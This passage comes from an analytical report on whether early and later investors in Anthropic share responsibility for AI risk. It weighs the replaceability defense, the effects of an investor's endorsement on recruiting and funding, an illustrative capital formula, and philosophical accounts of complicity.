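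Tallinn gave a related explanation on Hsu's podcast. He thinks talented researchers prefer to work for leaders who admit that AI could get out of hand. He sees the enormous sums Mark Zuckerberg has paid to recruit them for Meta as some evidence that leaders who seem dismissive of that risk have to pay more. Anthropic's founders would have had this recruiting advantage whoever their investors were.

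Early employees could say what persuaded them to join. One who joined in 2021 wrote in a short reply to critics in 2025 that Anthropic had seemed "an extraordinarily good way to help make AI go well". The reply didn't mention Anthropic's investors, but it was so short that the omission doesn't prove much. Before starting, this employee had also written down some things that would be reasons to quit. Private notes like these would be better evidence than later memories, because people writing in 2021 didn't know that the investors would become controversial. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is a public account of such a move, but it dates from 2025, when candidates could judge Anthropic by its own record.

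Staff lists are a cruder test of whether safety-minded backers attract researchers. Howie Lempel, discussing where OpenAI's safety researchers had gone, believed that none of the seven members of its former Reflection team had left for Anthropic and that four were still at OpenAI. If such backers had been a very strong attraction, some of the seven would probably have moved. But the group is tiny, and Lempel thought the result might change if senior people counted for more or other teams were included. Lempel also didn't know why people had left OpenAI.

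Anthropic's hiring records would be the best evidence on Tallinn's guess. Investors' names can't have influenced anyone who accepted a job before those investors committed. If acceptances jumped soon after candidates learned who was investing, mainly among those who didn't already know the founders, the guess would look much stronger. Recruiters' messages would show whether they mentioned him or Moskovitz. Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's early recruiting emails public, and Anthropic's may come out someday too.

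## Whether endorsement defeats the replaceability defense

If Tallinn is right that safety-minded investors helped Anthropic recruit, then money was not all they contributed. That isn't enough to defeat the replaceability defense, because other investors might have helped just as much, or the help might have done no harm. A complete objection needs these steps:

1. An investor answers for the whole difference the investment makes, including any difference made by the investor's name.
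2. A respected investor's name brings the lab money, staff or political cover.
3. Whoever would have invested instead would have brought less.
4. The extra resources make AI more dangerous overall.
5. So the investor bears some responsibility for the added danger, even if someone else would have supplied every dollar.

Defenders can hardly reject the first step, since their argument starts from the premise that investors are responsible for the difference they make. The next three steps are open to dispute. Someone who expects the lab to do good will reject the fourth, but can accept the second and third and take credit for the result.

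### Other famous names

The third step fails if the replacement would have been equally respected. That is likely in a late round, when dozens of well-known firms want to join and one of them would probably take the vacant place. It is much less likely in a first round, when few other investors would have had Tallinn's standing among AI safety researchers. The job seekers on AngelList also responded to the difference between a top investor and an average one, so investors are not all interchangeable as endorsers.

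The second step looks weakest once a lab is famous. In October 2026, Anthropic received something close to the opposite of an endorsement when Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, asked Amodei to pause the public offering until the company had dealt with its safety and governance problems. Levine oversees pension funds that manage $330 billion for more than 750,000 people, and he warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could sharply lower the share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* (Johnson, 2026) describes other investors and researchers raising concerns the day before trading began.

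Dina reports that Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range about five weeks after Levine's letter. Some buyers may have stayed away because of the letter, but too few to matter. If public criticism from someone in his position had no visible effect, praise from a similar person would probably have had little effect either.

Some backers still matter when a lab is already famous. Anthropic was well known in Washington by June 2026, yet a call from Amazon's chief executive still influenced officials. Even a tiny effect on investors could be worth a lot of money to a lab raising tens of billions of dollars.

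### Money for a safer lab

Some investors accept that their name attracts money but say it moves that money from reckless labs to a careful one. This reply to the fourth step is sound only if the lab is safe enough to make up for any new money their name brings into AI.

Suppose an endorsement brings a lab $20 million, half of it from rivals. The rivals lose $10 million, and AI as a whole gains $10 million. Total harm then falls only if the endorsed lab does less than half as much harm per dollar as its rivals. In general, the ratio of the lab's harm per dollar to its rivals' must be smaller than the share of the new money that comes from rivals. If that share is a tenth, the lab must do less than a tenth as much harm per dollar.

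An investor who thinks the lab's spending does more good than harm, perhaps because other labs copy its safety research, would treat h as negative and welcome the endorsement in either case. At the other extreme, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin asks what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone a bit earlier than OpenAI would have. If both labs are equally likely to build such a system, h is about 1, and an endorsement that brings any new money into AI makes things worse. But people who prefer Anthropic think it is less likely to build one, and Samin's question doesn't address that. They should also count the harm from rivals that speed up to keep pace with a better-funded Anthropic, which would raise h.

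### Conditions on the money

An investor might also ask for something in return, such as outside testing or a seat on the board. If the lab agrees, the investment could make AI safer even though it gives the lab more money.

This reply is hard to reconcile with the replaceability defense. If another investor would provide the same money on the same terms without conditions, the lab has little reason to accept conditions from anyone. An investor can bargain only if the lab wants something other investors can't supply, and a respected name may be one such thing. So an investor who wins real concessions has probably given the lab something hard to replace.

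Levine had little to bargain with. New York City's exposure to Anthropic was less than $10 million, held through private funds, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. Anthropic still started talking to him after the letter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). The same week, Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get employee-level access to assess the risks.

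There is no evidence that Levine caused that concession. Amodei had already proposed outside auditors in September, and an arrangement like METR's probably takes more than a few days to negotiate. The concession evidently didn't satisfy Levine, because in early November he repeated his warning and added a complaint about weak shareholder rights, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). SOC Investment Group asked Goldman Sachs, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the offering, but it went ahead.

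Investors might have more leverage if they acted together. In May 2026 Levine joined New York State's comptroller and the head of California's largest public pension fund in objecting to the reported governance plans for SpaceX's public offering. The three managed more than $1 trillion, according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026). A company would find it harder to replace that much money than one city's. But the officials were objecting to terms they disliked, which is much less than getting a safety commitment.

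Bargaining before investing also helps. Anthropic's founders and a separate trust control the company, so ordinary shareholders can't vote in new safety rules, and any conditions have to be in the contract from the start. A lab is most likely to agree to conditions when it has few other offers, which is also when the investor's money and name are hardest to replace.

### A rough estimate

A simple formula shows how the money and the name compare:

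Extra capital for AI = a × M + s × F × (1 − d)

- M is the investor's own money.
- a is the share of it that nobody would have replaced.
- F is the follow-on capital.
- s is the net endorsement effect, as a share of F.
- d is the share of the money attracted by the endorsement that comes from rival labs.

The inputs in the table are illustrative, though $65 billion is what Anthropic raised in its Series H.

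| | Early backer | Sovereign co-lead | Small buyer in an oversubscribed offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money (M) | $50 million | $1 billion | $10,000 |
| Share nobody would replace (a) | 5% | 2% | About 0 |
| Follow-on capital (F) | $580 million | $65 billion | Any amount |
| Net endorsement effect (s) | 5% | 0.2% | About 0 |
| Share drawn from rivals (d) | 50% | 50% | Any share |
| **Extra capital from the money** | $2.5 million | $20 million | About 0 |
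| **Extra capital from the endorsement** | $14.5 million | $65 million | About 0 |
| **Total** | $17 million | $85 million | About 0 |

With these inputs, the early backer's name matters almost six times as much as its money, and the sovereign fund's name matters about three times as much as its money. The sovereign fund adds more in total, but the early backer adds more per dollar invested, at 34 cents compared with 8.5 cents for the sovereign fund.

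A small buyer adds nothing because other investors want the same shares and nobody is watching who gets them. Investors ordered nearly $500 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026). Even if three-quarters of that amount did not reflect real demand, the remaining amount, about $125 billion, would still exceed the $81 billion of stock on sale.

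The results depend heavily on s:

| Net endorsement effect | Early backer's total | Sovereign co-lead's total |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | $17 million | $85 million |
| Zero | $2.5 million | $20 million |
| Equally large but negative | −$12 million | −$45 million |

If s is zero, the replaceability defense is nearly right, since each investor adds only a small fraction of what they invest. A negative s means the replacement would have attracted more money than the investor did, perhaps because the investor took a more famous firm's place or because the investor's politics put people off. The investment then reduces the total, so someone who wants less money in AI should welcome it.

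The early backer's endorsement adds more than its money if s is above about 0.9%. An s that high is plausible for a young lab, given that founders in Hsu's study accepted valuations 10 to 14% lower to get a reputable investor. But it is far from certain, because experienced angel investors showed no clear response to backers' names. For the sovereign fund, s only has to be above 0.06%. Researchers could not distinguish an effect that small from zero, so the $65 million figure is little more than a guess.

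The formula also leaves out what displaced investors do with their money. If the early backer hadn't invested, others would have supplied $47.5 million of the $50 million. Suppose that half of this money now goes to rival labs and that the backer's own money would otherwise have stayed out of AI. The investment then adds another $23.75 million to the field, more than the formula counts for the money and the endorsement combined. Under the same assumptions, the sovereign fund's investment adds another $490 million.

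The formula also leaves out recruits and political cover. Those omissions matter most for the early backer, whose name might attract a researcher worth more to the lab than $14.5 million.

### Disclaimers, quiet investment and refusal

An investor who wants the shares but not the endorsement effect could publicly say that the investment isn't an endorsement. But saying so is free and the investment is expensive, so Spence's theory of signaling suggests that people will give more weight to the investment. An experiment that Feltovich helped to run provides some support for this. It used a trust game, in which one player decides whether to give money to another, who can share the returns or keep them all. Players cooperated substantially more when the first player could see what the second had done before, but messages from the second player had little effect. In some other laboratory experiments,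 however, people have followed advice more readily than they copied the adviser's choices.

The effect of a disclaimer also depends on what it denies. If an investor says "I expect this company to make money, but I'm not sure it should exist," researchers who read the statement can no longer take the investment as a sign of moral approval, which could protect recruits from a false impression. But the statement doesn't weaken the financial signal, so other investors can still follow with their own money.

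Specific criticism from shareholders should work better than a standard disclaimer, because they lose money if it lowers the share price. Chung and Harbaugh found that people partly discount an expert's recommendation when they know the expert gains from it. By the same reasoning, people should give extra weight to a warning from someone who stands to lose by it.

The criticism also has to reach the people who hear the name. A recruiter can mention a famous investor without mentioning the investor's doubts. If a disclaimer reaches half the people who would have been impressed and completely changes their minds, the early backer's endorsement still adds about $7 million. An investor could do more by making the lab promise not to use their name in recruiting or fundraising.

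Quiet investment goes further, since people can't respond to an investor's name if they never hear it. Perfect secrecy would cut the early backer's total from $17 million to $2.5 million. But the lab has a reason to tell promising recruits and hesitant investors in confidence, and the name may influence them most. Secrecy can also mislead people. If a hidden shareholder praises the lab or advises a government about it, listeners will assume the opinion is independent, as US agencies may have done with comments from company-funded nonprofits.

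A prominent investor's refusal keeps their money out of the company and can also send a signal, but only if people know about it and understand the reason. Investors often turn companies down over price, so people can't infer much about safety from an unexplained refusal. Dai's refusal was a costly protest against the risk, but he didn't describe it publicly for about two years. Levine's letter made news immediately, but the city had so little invested that his stand cost it almost nothing. A safety-minded philanthropist who publicly turned down a share of Anthropic's first round would have made a protest that was both costly and widely known, at a time when the company had few other backers.

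The most informative refusals come from people who rarely refuse, such as a philanthropist who funds almost every safety-minded project.

Investors who sometimes refuse may also earn more trust. Cooper and colleagues set up an experimental joint venture in which a leader knew more than the followers about the likely returns and often had more to gain from investing. Followers were more likely to take later advice from leaders who had passed up chances to recommend a potentially profitable investment. So a donor who publicly refuses one lab may give the next one a more valuable endorsement, and should choose that lab more carefully.

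### Taking part in a wrong

This report has so far treated an investor's responsibility as depending on the effects of investing. But some philosophers think taking part in a wrong can be objectionable regardless of what difference it makes.

Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many crews took part that no single airman changed the number of deaths. Kutz still holds each airman accountable, because each intentionally took part in what the group did. According to the summary *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, each airman therefore owes something that a person who stayed at home doesn't, such as regret and self-scrutiny, though each isn't guilty of 35,000 killings.

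If building frontier AI is wrong, an investor who knowingly funds it and lends it a respected name is taking part in a similar way. The replaceability defense would then fail at its first premise, and nobody would need to measure endorsement effects. But many investors deny that building frontier AI is wrong, and Kutz's principle can't settle whether it is. The principle also fits some investors better than others. A firm that leads a round clearly intends to take part in the lab's project, while a teacher whose pension fund owns a few shares in the lab may not know about the investment.

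Lepora and Goodin are less help to the critics than they may first appear. In their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), blame for complicity depends on four things:

- how bad the main wrong is
- how responsible the accomplice is for contributing
- how much the contribution did or might have done
- how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose

An accomplice doesn't have to share that purpose. Contributing knowingly is enough, but the contribution must be actually or potentially causal. In a later summary, Lepora and Goodin (2017) say that involvement which contributes nothing to a wrong is something less than complicity.

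The word "potential" covers a wide range of cases. Lepora and Goodin describe four marksmen who all shoot the same victim. None of the shots was necessary, but any one of them would have been if the other three guns had jammed. An early investor is in a similar position, because the other investors could easily have dropped out. A small buyer's purchase in Anthropic's public offering would have been necessary only if hundreds of billions of dollars of other orders had disappeared.

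Complicity can also be justified. The review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. On this view, an accomplice has "a case to answer" but may have a good answer. An investor could say they joined a dangerous project to make it safer, and critics would then have to examine whether their involvement did so.

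The small buyer looks more like a donor in a case from Bazargan-Forward's *Complicity* (2017). A villain asks criminals for donations to hire an assassin and receives far more than the price. No single donation was needed, and some may never have been spent, yet it seems wrong to excuse every donor. Bazargan-Forward argues that people can be liable for what someone does on their behalf, whether or not they caused it. The donors wanted a murder and knew what they were paying for. Most buyers of a lab's shares want a profit, and because the founders hold most of the votes, the buyers have little say in what the lab does. It is therefore hard to argue that the lab acts on their behalf.

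A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, will object that refusing to invest protects nobody from dangerous AI if the lab does exactly the same things either way. Refusing may cost a lot, and Dai gave up a sum that could have paid for a great deal of safety research. A consequentialist can also explain why helping seems wrong even when the help isn't needed. People are often mistaken about whether they are needed, so a rule against helping prevents harm overall. An investor who is 95% sure that a $500 million round would succeed without them is still responsible for an expected $25 million, or 5% of the round.

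Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, accepts that argument for a rule but thinks it is incomplete. He considers an arms dealer who says somebody else would have made the same sales. Gardner argues that the rivals' sales don't simply cancel out the dealer's, because the dealer has to answer for his own. The dealer can cite the r. sales he prevented in his defense only if he dealt in order to prevent them, and a dealer who wants the profit can't claim that.

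Gardner's test distinguishes investors whom the replaceability defense treats alike. Tallinn said he invested to displace investors who didn't care about safety, so he can appeal to what others would have done. A venture firm can't do so if it invested for profit and thought about its replacement only when critics complained. The test doesn't excuse Tallinn entirely, since he might have been wrong about the effects. It also seems too strict on the firm, because people who might suffer from dangerous AI care whether there is more of it, not why somebody invested. The firm's motive is a reason to think worse of it, but if the firm was replaceable, stopping it would not have made anyone safer.

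### When followers choose for themselves

An endorser can also point out that the investors who followed did so voluntarily, and often had large research staffs of their own. Some legal theorists go further and say that one person can influence another's voluntary act but can't, strictly speaking, cause it.

Bazargan-Forward tests that idea with two ways of killing an enemy. In one, somebody asks a friend to do it, expecting a 60% chance that the friend will agree. In the other, they build a machine that works 60% of the time. Both attempts succeed. The person who asked a friend seems no less to blame than the one who built the machine, although the friend is also to blame.

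The same goes for investors. If a lead investor knows that its name will probably bring in $400 million, it can't ignore that money just because other people will be the ones investing it. It can allow for the chance that they won't invest, since an act that is less likely to do harm is usually less wrong. But s is already an average over the followers who join and those who don't, so discounting the endorsement again because followers are free to refuse would count the chance of refusal twice.

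The lead's responsibility doesn't reduce the followers' responsibility either. In the earlier example, a famous firm invests $100 million and draws $400 million from others, while a family office in its place would have left the lab with $200 million in all. The firm's decision therefore adds $300 million. If nobody would have replaced the followers, their decisions add $400 million. These figures total $700 million, although the lab raised only $500 million, because some of the money depended on both decisions. Responsibility is therefore not a fixed amount to be divided among the investors.

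A better test is what each person knew and could have found out. A fund with analysts and access to the lab's accounts should answer for its own judgment, whoever led the round. The lead has more to answer for when its followers can't easily check, as with first-time angel investors or job seekers who see only a famous name. If the lead tells them its doubts about the lab's safety before they commit, they take the risk knowingly, but if it keeps those doubts to itself and lets the lab advertise its name, it bears much of the responsibility for what they decide.
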